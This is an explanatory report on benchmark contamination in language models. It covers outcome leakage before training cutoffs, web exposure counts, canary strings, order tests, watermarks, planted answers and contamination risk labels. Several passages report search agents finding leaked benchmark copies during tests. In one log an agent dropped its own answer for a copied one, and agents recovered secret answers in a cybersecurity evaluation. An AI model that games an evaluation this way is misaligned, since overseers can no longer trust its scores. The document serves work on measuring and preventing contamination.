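Instructing the model to ignore later events does not solve this. Qian and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to predict economic figures, first with no date and then with the instruction to answer as of the end of the previous month. The share of answers containing a claim to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. When the prompt gave the date as 31 December 2020, GPT-5's answer disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave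 a "prediction" of $55.51, which was exactly right.

An evaluator also cannot simply keep the facts that a model labels as unknown. GPT-5 correctly answered 75 per cent of questions about such facts from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33 per cent for those from after it. Chance was about 27 per cent.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a forecast a great deal. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40 per cent chance to an event that did happen. Its error would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the error falls by three quarters, to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

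Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of a model on material that differed only in its invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. One report per question lowered the first copy's error by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and 64 per question lowered it by 0.063. The copies' errors did not differ on questions without reports.

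They then looked for jumps at the cutoffs of released models. GPT-5.5's advantage over earlier GPT-5 models, which had made their forecasts before the outcomes, was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. Against models from other developers, the jump was only 0.034, which could be due to chance. The same comparison found no significant jump for three other leading models at their own cutoffs, but it could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

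Such jumps are harder to see when an outcome is nearly certain before it becomes official. An election result may be clear on the night but take weeks to certify. If the record gives only the certification date, a model with a cutoff between election night and certification would appear not to have been trained on the result. The answer field should therefore give the date of the first reliable public report as well as the official date.

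## Measuring whether an item is on the web

Once an item is public, copies may spread widely or not at all. The exposure field records how widely the item, its answer or its source appears in places that supply training data or search results. Nobody can search all of those places, so a usable entry states the text collection searched, the date, the search rule and the number of copies found.

The entry should give separate counts of pages with the question, pages with the answer, and pages with both. On 1 July 2026, three web pages had the ferry question and the inquiry's report had the answer, but no page had both. Training on the three pages would have exposed a model to the question's wording but not to the answer. A search for the question's text would miss the report, even though a model trained on it could have learned the answer.

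It is hard to count the pages that give an item's answer by searching for the answer alone, because a reference answer such as "C" or "42" appears on millions of unrelated pages. Researchers usually search for the question and then check whether the matching pages also give the answer.

A higher count does not always mean a bigger advantage. Ravaut and colleagues describe experiments in which Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch with test material added to its training data. This raised scores on all four datasets, but they did not rise steadily with the number of copies.

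### Searching 83 terabytes of text

Web crawls are too large to scan in full for every search. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that finds exact strings in very large collections. They indexed the Pile, a 1.3-terabyte collection with text up to 2020; DCLM-baseline, 17 terabytes of filtered pages from a decade of Common Crawl; and seven complete crawls from January to July 2025.

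The engine uses a compressed index known as an FM-index, which starts from an alphabetical list of every ending of the text. The word "banana" has six endings:

| Ending, in alphabetical order | Letter just before it |
|---|---|
| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | none |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

The program counts "ana" by working backwards from its last letter. Three endings start with "a", and the letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. Both endings that start with "na" have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice. Counting needs only the right-hand column, which compresses well, and some letter counts. To locate matches, the program stores the position of every 32nd ending and works out the others as needed.

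The index is 44 per cent of the size of the text, while an earlier engine that stored the full list needed about six times the size of the text. Building the index took 99 days on one large machine. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string in DCLM-baseline takes less than two seconds.

Xu and colleagues used the engine to label benchmark items in four steps:

1. Cut the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at each word. For reading-comprehension tests, use the passage instead.
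2. Look up each string in the collection.
3. Calculate the share of strings that occur at least once.
4. Label the item "clean" if the share is below 20 per cent, "suspicious" from 20 to just under 80 per cent, and "dirty" from 80 per cent.

The ferry question has 235 characters, which give 33 strings. At least 27 must match for the question to be labeled dirty, and at least 7 for it to be labeled suspicious. The search is sensitive to capital letters and punctuation, so small differences in a web copy can change the label. The table assumes only one copy is online.

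| How the web copy differs | Matching strings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 33 (100%) | Dirty |
| "motor" for "engine" | 28 (85%) | Dirty |
| A curly apostrophe in "ship's" | 25 (76%) | Suspicious |
| "motor" for "engine" and "switched" for "changed" | 18 (55%) | Suspicious |
| A line break after each sentence | 9 (27%) | Suspicious |

The line breaks disrupt matching more than two changed words do, although any reader would call the page with those breaks an exact copy. The labels also don't show how many copies exist. One matching page is enough for an item to be labeled dirty, and the matching strings could even come from different pages.

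### Rates for well-known benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied this to 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items from each of the larger ones. They report that 27.7 per cent of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, were dirty in DCLM-baseline. The rate was 16.2 per cent for MMLU-Pro, a harder version, and 32.6 per cent for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their full results list slightly different DCLM figures for MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which appear below so that all the columns come from the same source.

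| Dirty items (%) | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.5 | 16.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 2025 crawl is newer than DCLM-baseline but has lower rates for the first four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because DCLM-baseline is larger and consists of good pages selected from many years of crawling, while the 2025 data come from one unfiltered crawl. A statement such as "28 per cent of MMLU is on the web" is therefore incomplete without the name of the collection.

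### Why an exposure count needs a date

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online bulletin run by the same team, reports dirty rates for successive crawls. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the rate was 0.7 per cent in one crawl from spring 2025, 74.2 per cent in the next, and 7.3 per cent in June. The rate for MGSM, which consists of translated GSM8K questions, rose from 0.8 to 72.8 per cent between the same first two crawls. Most likely, one crawl picked up a few pages containing most of the test set and the next crawl missed them.

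Each crawl visits a different selection of pages. Common Crawl's *June 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.38 billion pages, including 713 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. In December 2025, Common Crawl added another 783 million. In August 2026, the most recent column in the bulletin was still for the June 2025 crawl.

A drop in the count does not undo earlier exposure. A developer that pools several years of crawls will include the one with three quarters of GSM8K, even if the pages are no longer on the web. For a model trained on these pooled crawls, the highest count before its training cutoff is more informative than the latest count.

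The date of a count also has to suit the model's cutoff. The ferry question's count from 1 July 2026 could be too high for a model with a cutoff of 15 May, and too low for one with a cutoff of 31 August, because copies may have appeared in July and August. No single count suits both models, so the author can keep every dated count instead of overwriting the old one.

### What a match can mean

A dirty question may appear on the web without its answer, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read about 850 characters of the text around one matching string from each dirty item.

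| What the model found (% of dirty items) | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the exact answer | 82.6 | 58 |
| Question with the answer in other words | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the answer | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text | 1 | 3 |

The share without an answer may be too high, because an answer key at the foot of a long page would fall outside the extract. The unrelated matches came from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unconnected sentences.

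Some copies of benchmark items on the web have wrong answers. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches they examined to a dataset that tests whether models can spot mistakes. The dataset repeats GSM8K questions with faulty working and incorrect final answers. Training on it would expose a model to the questions but might make it worse at answering them.

A match may also be the page the item came from. One match for an AIME 2024 problem led to the website that publishes the contest, and one for SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, led to a page recording the original code change. Angulo and colleagues would class such matches as derivative rather than direct contamination. An author who copies items from a public source should count matches to that source separately, or every item will appear to have leaked.

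Even when a page has the question and the right answer, a developer may have filtered it out or never have used that crawl.

### What a miss can mean

In the bulletin, no crawl or collection contained more than one dirty problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Yet *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5-Base, a base model that had not yet been post-trained, reproduced 73.8 per cent of HumanEval. A problem counted only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer. Another base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, was given one HumanEval problem, solved it and then wrote out the next problems in the test set, in order.

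Web crawls are a substitute for training data, which most developers don't disclose, and in this case they were a poor one. The problems may have reached MiMo through code repositories or collections of exercises, which a search of ordinary web pages would not cover. The crawls may also have contained the problems with different spacing, since 14 of the 164 were suspicious in the January 2025 crawl. Either way, a count of zero did not rule out that MiMo had trained on the problems.

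The number of items found on the web depends on the search rule. Ravaut and colleagues describe a study that used Bing to find candidate pages, then counted an item as contaminated if its similarity to a page in Common Crawl exceeded a threshold. The study flagged 1 per cent of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and 47 per cent of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Infini-gram mini found no dirty WinoGrande items. Searches that tolerate rewording find copies that exact matching misses, so an exposure count should be reported with its search rule.

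### Exposure through testing

Some exposure leaves no trace on the web. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send it the questions, and the provider may keep them. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year of ChatGPT and estimated that 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets had been exposed in this way.

Balloccu and colleagues found 212 relevant papers and sorted them by how the researchers had accessed the models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through its API, the interface for programmers. In 90 of the papers, the researchers had used the website. Balloccu and colleagues added up the samples in those papers, assuming that a team had used a whole dataset unless it mentioned using a subset. When several papers used the same dataset,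 Balloccu and colleagues counted only the largest amount.

The total is an estimate of what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it OpenAI used. Much of it may not have been test material either. About 94 per cent came from datasets in which the papers did not separate training from test items. The 5.6 per cent that came from portions labelled as test or development data still amounts to roughly 260,000 samples.

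Balloccu and colleagues argue that the benchmark questions researchers send to a model's provider could be more useful for training than ordinary web text, because researchers include instructions for the task and sometimes worked examples with the correct answers. The provider would find these questions hard to filter out, since each one is inside a prompt and the researcher may have changed its wording.

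A web search would report zero exposure for a private benchmark's items even after they have been sent to model providers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, keeps its live items off the web and asks providers not to train on them or store them. Not every provider offers such terms, so some models receive the items under standard conditions. For a private benchmark, this field of the record should therefore also list which providers have received each item, when, and under what terms.

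### When an agent finds the benchmark during a test

Copies on the web also allow contamination by the acquired route, because an agent with a search tool may find them during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They tested three Perplexity search agents on questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with 448 graduate-level science questions, each asked four times.

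A program checked the addresses of the pages each agent retrieved and flagged a question if any address belonged to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and contained the benchmark's name. It flagged about 3.4 per cent of HLE questions for all three agents, 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of GPQA questions. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded open copies. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted that instead.

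On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 percentage points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. Across all of HLE, the effect is at most about half a point, which would matter only in a close ranking.

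Hugging Face was probably not the only source of copied answers. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had evidently helped, though some may have supplied new facts rather than copied answers. The date filter was also imperfect because it relied on information that some pages lack. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even with search turned off.

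An agent can retrieve a benchmark page without reading the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three events: a benchmark-related address appears in the search results, a page contains the question's wording or context, or a page contains both the question and its answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks.

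The agent's accuracy improved reliably only when it found the answer. Questions whose search results included a benchmark-related web address had higher scores on four benchmarks and lower scores on two. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the items. Its provisional answers were right 19 per cent of the time just before it found a page with the answer and 79 per cent just after.

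Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination raised scores by up to 4 per cent, with the largest effect on a medical and biological subset of HLE. That figure looks too high, because they detected an explicit answer for only 3 of the subset's 149 questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points.

Exposure during a run depends heavily on the agent's search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. But Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Valyu's agent, which seems to search a narrower set of sources such as the medical database PubMed, visited no such pages for those questions. When the questions came from PubMed articles, it visited such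 pages for 78 per cent of them.

The Gemini result also shows that a high exposure rate may be a poor indicator of the score. Gemini answered 99 of the MedQA questions correctly with search and 97 without it. The score without search may itself be too high, since this exam set is old and widely copied.

These differences between agents are another reason to report what the agent found along with its score. Keeping answers off the web does not always protect them. Agents recovered secret answers in the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, although accounts differ on whether they reached the stored answer key.

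Testing agents with web search can also increase an item's exposure. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes how an agent's searches can leave traces on the web for later agents to find. Han and colleagues published their complete logs so that others could check the results, but warned that shared logs can spread benchmark items beyond their original source.

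## Canary strings and other embedded marks

An exposure count rarely covers developers' own training data. For indirect evidence about that data, a benchmark's author can mark the benchmark before releasing it, then look for traces of the mark in trained models. The simplest mark is a canary string, a unique random string with no other purpose.

A developer can search its training data for a canary string and drop every file that contains it. An outsider can ask a finished model to reproduce the string. If the model gets it right without looking it up, the string was almost certainly in the model's training data.

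BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, popularized the idea in 2022. Its creators wanted the string in the task files and in anything written about the benchmark, so that developers could filter out both. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, has its own string. Many later benchmarks added text to BIG-bench's string, so a developer that filters on the original also removes these benchmarks, even ones it doesn't know about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, as an example of a benchmark that carries one of these established strings.

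Reusing a canary string across benchmarks makes filtering easier but makes it harder to test for contamination, because when a model reproduces the string, an outsider cannot tell which of the benchmarks it came from.

### Asking a model for the string

A typical canary string has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. The usual format for random identifiers fixes 6 of those bits and leaves 122 random, so the chance of guessing the string in one try is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. A trillion guesses would raise the chance to only about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴.

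*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses a shorter string of 20 hexadecimal digits. That is at most 80 random bits, or 1 chance in 10²⁴ of guessing the string. These figures assume that a random number generator chose the digits. A string made up by a person or a language model would be easier to guess, but still very hard.

A web search is a more likely source of error. On Meta's chat site, one user asked Llama 3.1 405B for BIG-bench's canary string and found that the model had looked it up. The user then switched to another site, which apparently had no search tool, and the model gave the correct string on the third request.

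A model's failure to produce the string is weak evidence that it never trained on the string. Llama had said in its previous reply that it had no specific knowledge of the string. GPT-4o mini, which the same user tested, invented a string when the user spelt the benchmark's name "BIG-BENCH", and usually recognized the benchmark only when the user wrote "BIG-bench". A model may also have trained on a string too few times to memorize it.

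### Marking the benchmark or each item

Most canaries mark a file or a whole benchmark. This suits developers, who filter whole documents and would rather search for one string than thousands. It is also less work for the author, who can put the string at the top of the file without changing the questions.

The drawback is that a question copied on its own loses the string. The ferry question's canary is in the benchmark file, so if someone copies only the question into a forum post, a filter that looks for the canary will let the post through. *MedPhysBench* reduces this risk by attaching the same string to every item, so anyone who copies a complete item also copies the string. But if a model reproduced the string, that would show only that its training data contained the string.

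A different canary string for each item could show which items a model was trained on, but models memorize repeated text much better than text they train on once. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, a shared string appears 1,000 times per copy of the benchmark, while an item's own string appears once. Earlier research suggests that tests of memorization start to work at about 10 to 30 repetitions, so an outsider would rarely be able to extract an item's own string from a model. The developer would also have to filter on 1,000 strings instead of one.

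An author could get some of the benefits of both shared and unique strings by giving every item a shared string followed by a few digits of its own. Developers would filter on the shared part, and auditors could use the digits to trace copies they found on the web. The extra text lengthens every question, and an evaluator has to decide whether to leave it in the prompt. One reason to leave it in is that saved prompts would then carry the mark. Anthropic recommends attaching canary strings to both test questions and models' responses to them.

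Unlike an embedded mark, the hash in an item record lets a benchmark's creators prove later that they did not change the items. *MedPhysBench* publishes a hash of the parameters of its 1,200 private test items. If these items leak, its creators can generate a new test set with a new secret key.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

Users have reported getting BIG-bench's canary string from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama, and later from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers had different filtering policies.

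Anthropic reported that it had removed documents containing the BIG-bench or Alignment Research Center canary strings from Opus 4.5's training data, along with whole collections of related documents in some cases. Yet users report that the model can reproduce the BIG-bench string, and there is no public explanation. A line break or stray space may have hidden a copy from an exact search, or the string may have entered at a training stage that the filter did not cover. Unusual formatting may also explain how the AIME problems got past Anthropic's other filters.

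*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the canary string, and concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google has since confirmed that the company does not filter on canary strings and instead removes text that contains benchmark questions.

Under this policy, a model's knowledge of the string is weaker evidence that it trained on the benchmark. Blog posts and forum threads about canary strings sometimes print them, as do posts by people who have tested a model for one. A filter that looks for questions would leave such pages in, and Gemini could have learned the string from them without training on any BIG-bench tasks. Opus 4.5 could have learned it the same way, but Anthropic said it had removed documents containing the string. At least one such document therefore probably escaped the filter,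 whether or not it contained test items.

Orr considers Google's method stronger than canary filtering for keeping test questions out of training data. It should catch a question that someone has quoted without the string, or a transcript of a model working through the question. Critics consider Google's method weaker, because canary strings are an easy way to remove related material that doesn't quote the questions. A string can also protect an obscure benchmark that Google does not know to look for.

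Orr's argument is the stronger one when a benchmark is famous, because its questions circulate widely without the canary string. For a small new benchmark, the string may be the only protection. The two filters miss different documents, so a developer has good reason to use both, as Orr would also prefer.

Developers' documents for 2026 models add little. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic referred readers to the Opus 4.5 card for its decontamination methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its data filtering as "including deduplication and classification". Its table of contents lists blocklists for two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the web-search test BrowseComp, but no section on decontamination. Public canary tests of 2026 models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the newest models still reproduce BIG-bench's string.

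### How questions lose their canaries

A canary filter works only if the string stays with the question and the developer looks for it. Many ordinary steps separate the string from the question. Programs that extract the main text of a web page often discard headers, footers and hidden fields, where authors are likely to put a canary. People who re-upload a benchmark in a new format may copy only the questions and answers. People discussing a hard question online will rarely include the canary, and a model that rewrites the text may drop it.

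Other people remove the string on purpose. *we built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* describes a free download portal that adds a canary to a dataset and checks for automated visitors before allowing a download. The announcement calls the tool a first step and acknowledges that people can strip canaries from documents and that sophisticated scrapers can get past the check very cheaply.

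Adding a canary late protects only against later crawls. Researchers posted about 250,000 transcripts of a safety experiment online without a canary, which one of them later called a mistake. They have since added one, but any copies that crawlers made earlier don't contain it.

### Tests with a known error rate

A canary test depends on a model reproducing a string exactly. Other marks leave a fainter trace across a whole benchmark, which researchers use statistical tests to detect. The null hypothesis is roughly that the model did not train on the marked benchmark, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if that hypothesis is true.

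*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) calls a watermark test valid at level α if its false-positive rate is at most α. For a test of models, validity at 0.05 means a clean model has at most a 5 per cent chance of a positive result. Power is the test's chance of detecting a real case. A valid test can have very little power, so a negative result may mean only that the test was too weak.

### The order of the items

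The oldest of these tests uses the order of a benchmark's items, a mark that almost every benchmark has. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, reasoned that if an author shuffles the questions before publishing them, a model that has not trained on the file should not favour the published order over any other. A model that has trained on it may have learned which question follows which.

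Their test has five steps:

1. Divide the file into consecutive blocks of items.
2. Record the log probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order.
5. Test whether the mean difference across all blocks is greater than zero.

Under the null hypothesis, the model is statistically independent of the dataset and the differences should average zero. The false-positive rate then approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. A simpler version shuffles the whole file and has an exact false-positive guarantee, but its p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1) for m shuffles, which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles.

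Both versions require that every order of the items was equally likely before publication. If the questions are numbered, even a model that never saw the benchmark will assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues therefore urge authors to shuffle their items and state that they did.

To measure the test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with ten shuffled test sets. The seven sets that appeared at least ten times all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. The three that appeared once had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, which would be unremarkable for a clean model. In further runs, the detection threshold was around four copies. A developer that removes duplicates could easily leave fewer than four.

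Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. But with about 30 tests, one or two p-values below 0.05 would be expected by chance, and they considered the Mistral result borderline significant after correcting for this. At least 14 of MMLU's 57 files seemed to have a meaningful order. Leaving those files out made the analysis possible, but the guarantee no longer held.

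*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the order test, along with two other methods, to choose models that had not trained on particular benchmarks. The test flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It is riskier to use the test to certify models as clean than to flag them, because it misses single copies, paraphrases, and reordered copies. It also needs log probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer.

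### Watermarked questions

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of a text. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a model rephrase each benchmark question. For each new token, a secret key and the previous two tokens select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green tokens, and the program makes the model more likely to choose one of them. In one science question, 47 per cent of the tokens were green after ordinary rephrasing and 73 per cent after strong watermarking.

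To test another model, an evaluator feeds it the watermarked questions and records the token it gives the highest probability at each position. Under the null hypothesis that the watermark did not influence these predictions, each has a 50 per cent chance of being green, and the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution. The binomial distribution requires independent predictions, so the program scores each combination of context and predicted token only once.

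In one run, about 47,000 predictions counted towards the test. A clean model would make about 23,500 green predictions, with a standard deviation of 108. The contaminated model made about 24,900, or 53 per cent, which is 13 standard deviations higher. The excess was only three percentage points, but the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁹.

That model had trained on the benchmark many times. Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, and included three watermarked benchmarks in up to 16 of those steps. The table gives the p-value and the gain in score, in percentage points.

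| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | Below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | Below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test detected every gain of more than about four points. It missed the three-point gain on ARC-Challenge at the usual 0.05 level, probably because that benchmark has the least text.

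Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that a model is clean. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 clean models and 10 contaminated ones, and flags those with p-values below 0.001. The test will flag about one clean model and at most 10 contaminated ones, so at least one in 11 flagged models is likely to be clean, far more than the supposed limit of one in 1,000.

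Rephrasing can also damage the questions. A small model spoiled a physics question that a larger one reworded successfully, and mathematics questions are hard to word differently. The test loses power if the suspect model tokenizes text differently from the model that rephrased the questions. A developer who wanted to cheat could reword the questions again or train only on the answers.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that this test missed contamination when a more moderate watermark appeared four times in a training set of 2 billion tokens. The paper's own method detected the contamination by comparing how well a model predicts the public wording with how well it predicts private rephrasings of the same questions. But *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) found that this method's false-positive rate on clean models can exceed the stated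 level. A clean model might predict the public wording better for reasons unrelated to contamination.

Huang and colleagues present a watermark that an evaluator can detect from a model's written output alone, so it can be used with closed models. They choose 250 random pairs of common words as a secret key. GPT-5 then edits the benchmark so that the two words of a pair appear in the same question more often. To test a model, they ask it to write 20,000 questions and check whether the words in the secret pairs appear together more often than those in other pairs.

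The null hypothesis is that the model's output is independent of the key. Suppose a tenth of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in the output. A random key of 250 pairs should include about 25 of these, and finding 45 would be very unlikely. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the exact probability. The test limits false positives for any clean model, whatever its writing habits, because the randomness comes from the choice of key. This limit no longer holds if an author tries several keys and reports only the best result.

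At the 0.05 level, the test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 10 of 60 for an output-only version of the earlier green-token test. Conditions were favourable because the models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, covered the marked questions three times. The results do not establish that the method would detect a benchmark included early in a large model's pretraining.

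### Planted answers

An author can also put the mark in the answer key. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced a tenth of the items in a test set with altered questions, each containing one of several stock phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" For each phrase, a program picks an answer option at random, and the key marks that option as correct for every question containing the phrase, even where it is wrong. A model that trained on the file may learn to choose that option whenever the phrase appears.

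To test a model, the evaluator finds the option it chooses most often after each phrase, and counts how many of these match the planted options. The null hypothesis is that the model's choices are independent of the random draw. With ten options, each phrase then has a 1 in 10 chance of matching. The probability of at least seven matches from eight phrases is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

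or less than one in a million. The calculation is exact even for a model that always picks "C" when unsure, because the program chose the planted options at random.

Using several phrases helps distinguish contaminated models from clean ones. With one phrase, two of the five clean models matched the planted option on MMLU-Pro questions by chance. With eight phrases, no clean model had more than one match, and every model had at least seven after a single pass of fine-tuning on the marked test set.

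The method also works, though less reliably, for open-ended questions if the planted answers begin with set phrases. The contaminated Llama 2 model matched only four of six planted openings, but that still gives a false-positive rate of 0.127 per cent.

The test needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on closed models. It cannot help with benchmarks that are already public. Cheng and colleagues do not promise to detect every contaminated model, since a developer might remove the planted behaviour, but they argue that the extra effort would discourage cheating. A developer who recognized the stock phrases could delete those items. Because of the planted answers, even honest users who score a model with the public key will mark most correct answers to the altered questions as wrong, so the benchmark's author has to run the official scoring or reveal which items to skip.

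### Evidence about a single item

The order, watermark and planted-answer tests give evidence about a dataset, but none of them can establish that a model trained on a particular item. The order test cannot be applied to a single item, and the watermark in one item is too faint. The MMLU questions used by Sander and colleagues have about 65 tokens each. If a contaminated model predicts green tokens 53 per cent of the time, one question yields about 34 green predictions, compared with 32 or 33 from a clean model. Chance alone moves the total by about four. An evaluator would need around 40 questions before a rate of 53 per cent gave a p-value of 0.001. A single planted answer is also weak evidence, because a clean model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching it.

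The mark field in an item record should therefore state what the mark covers. The entry for the ferry question could read: "Canary string in the file header, none on the item. Items shuffled before release on 15 April 2026. No watermark or planted answers." An auditor would then know that a search for the canary will miss copies of the question without the file header, and that the order test is valid for this benchmark. If a model failed that test, the result would apply to the benchmark as a whole, and the copy the model trained on might still have lacked the ferry question.

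## Low, medium and high risk labels

The ferry question has the risk label "medium". A risk label is the author's estimate of how likely it is that an item, or something close to it, was in a model's training data. Most developers keep that data private, so the author has to guess from what anyone can see, such as the topic, the source and whether the answer is public. Benchmark authors use nearly the same labels but assign them by different rules.

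### Three rules for choosing a label

*FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* rates each question's contamination risk by how common its topic is. "Low" means a new question specific to its source, "medium" a common concept on which similar questions may exist, and "high" a standard introductory topic that is almost certainly in training data. GPT-5.2, which wrote the questions, was also instructed to assess their risk, though it had no access to other developers' training data. The paper calls the label an estimate that nobody can check directly. It suggests comparing results by risk level but reports no scores by label.

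For Know2Guess, Meng and colleagues rated each question's contamination risk using three clues: how the source phrased the question, how well known the subject is, and how stereotyped the answer is. They labeled 194 of the answerable test questions low risk, 142 medium and 531 high. All of these questions, some with changes, come from five public question sets, so a crawler could have collected the originals of even the low-risk questions, along with their answers.

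In *AuDiR*, the flag depends on whether someone has published the question with its answer. Only one of the 201 items is high risk. It asks for the depth of a well from the sound of a falling stone, and it is the only item taken from an older benchmark. The team rejected other questions from that benchmark because their answers were public. *AuDiR* describes the flag as based on provenance and "not a measured guarantee".

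The table applies the three rules to four questions. The Know2Guess column is a rough reading, because its clues can point in different directions.

| Question | FormationEval's rule | Know2Guess's rule | *AuDiR*'s rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry question on 1 July 2026 | Low | Low | Lower |
| A newly written question asking what porosity means | High | High | Lower |
| "Fish and other aquatic organisms use gills to capture dissolved what?", from a public set of science questions | High | High | High |
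| An obscure question that an old benchmark published with its answer | Low | Low | High |

The rules disagree because they track different routes to contamination. A common topic mainly suggests distributional contamination, while a published question-and-answer pair suggests direct contamination. A "low" label alone could therefore mean that the topic is rare or that the answer is unpublished, so the record should name the rule. It should also date the label, because the risk can change. Under *AuDiR*'s rule, the ferry question would become high risk as soon as someone posted it with the inquiry's finding.

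### What the annotator cannot see

An item's chance of reaching a model depends partly on the developer's quality filters. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, tested how such filters treat benchmark items. The team wrote out 35 items from three benchmarks, each as a document with its solution, and scored them with four filters that developers use to pick good web text. The filters that select the most useful training text also tended to rank the benchmark items higher. A leaked item may therefore be more likely than an ordinary page to survive filtering, but the size of the difference depends on the filter, which the annotator has probably never seen.

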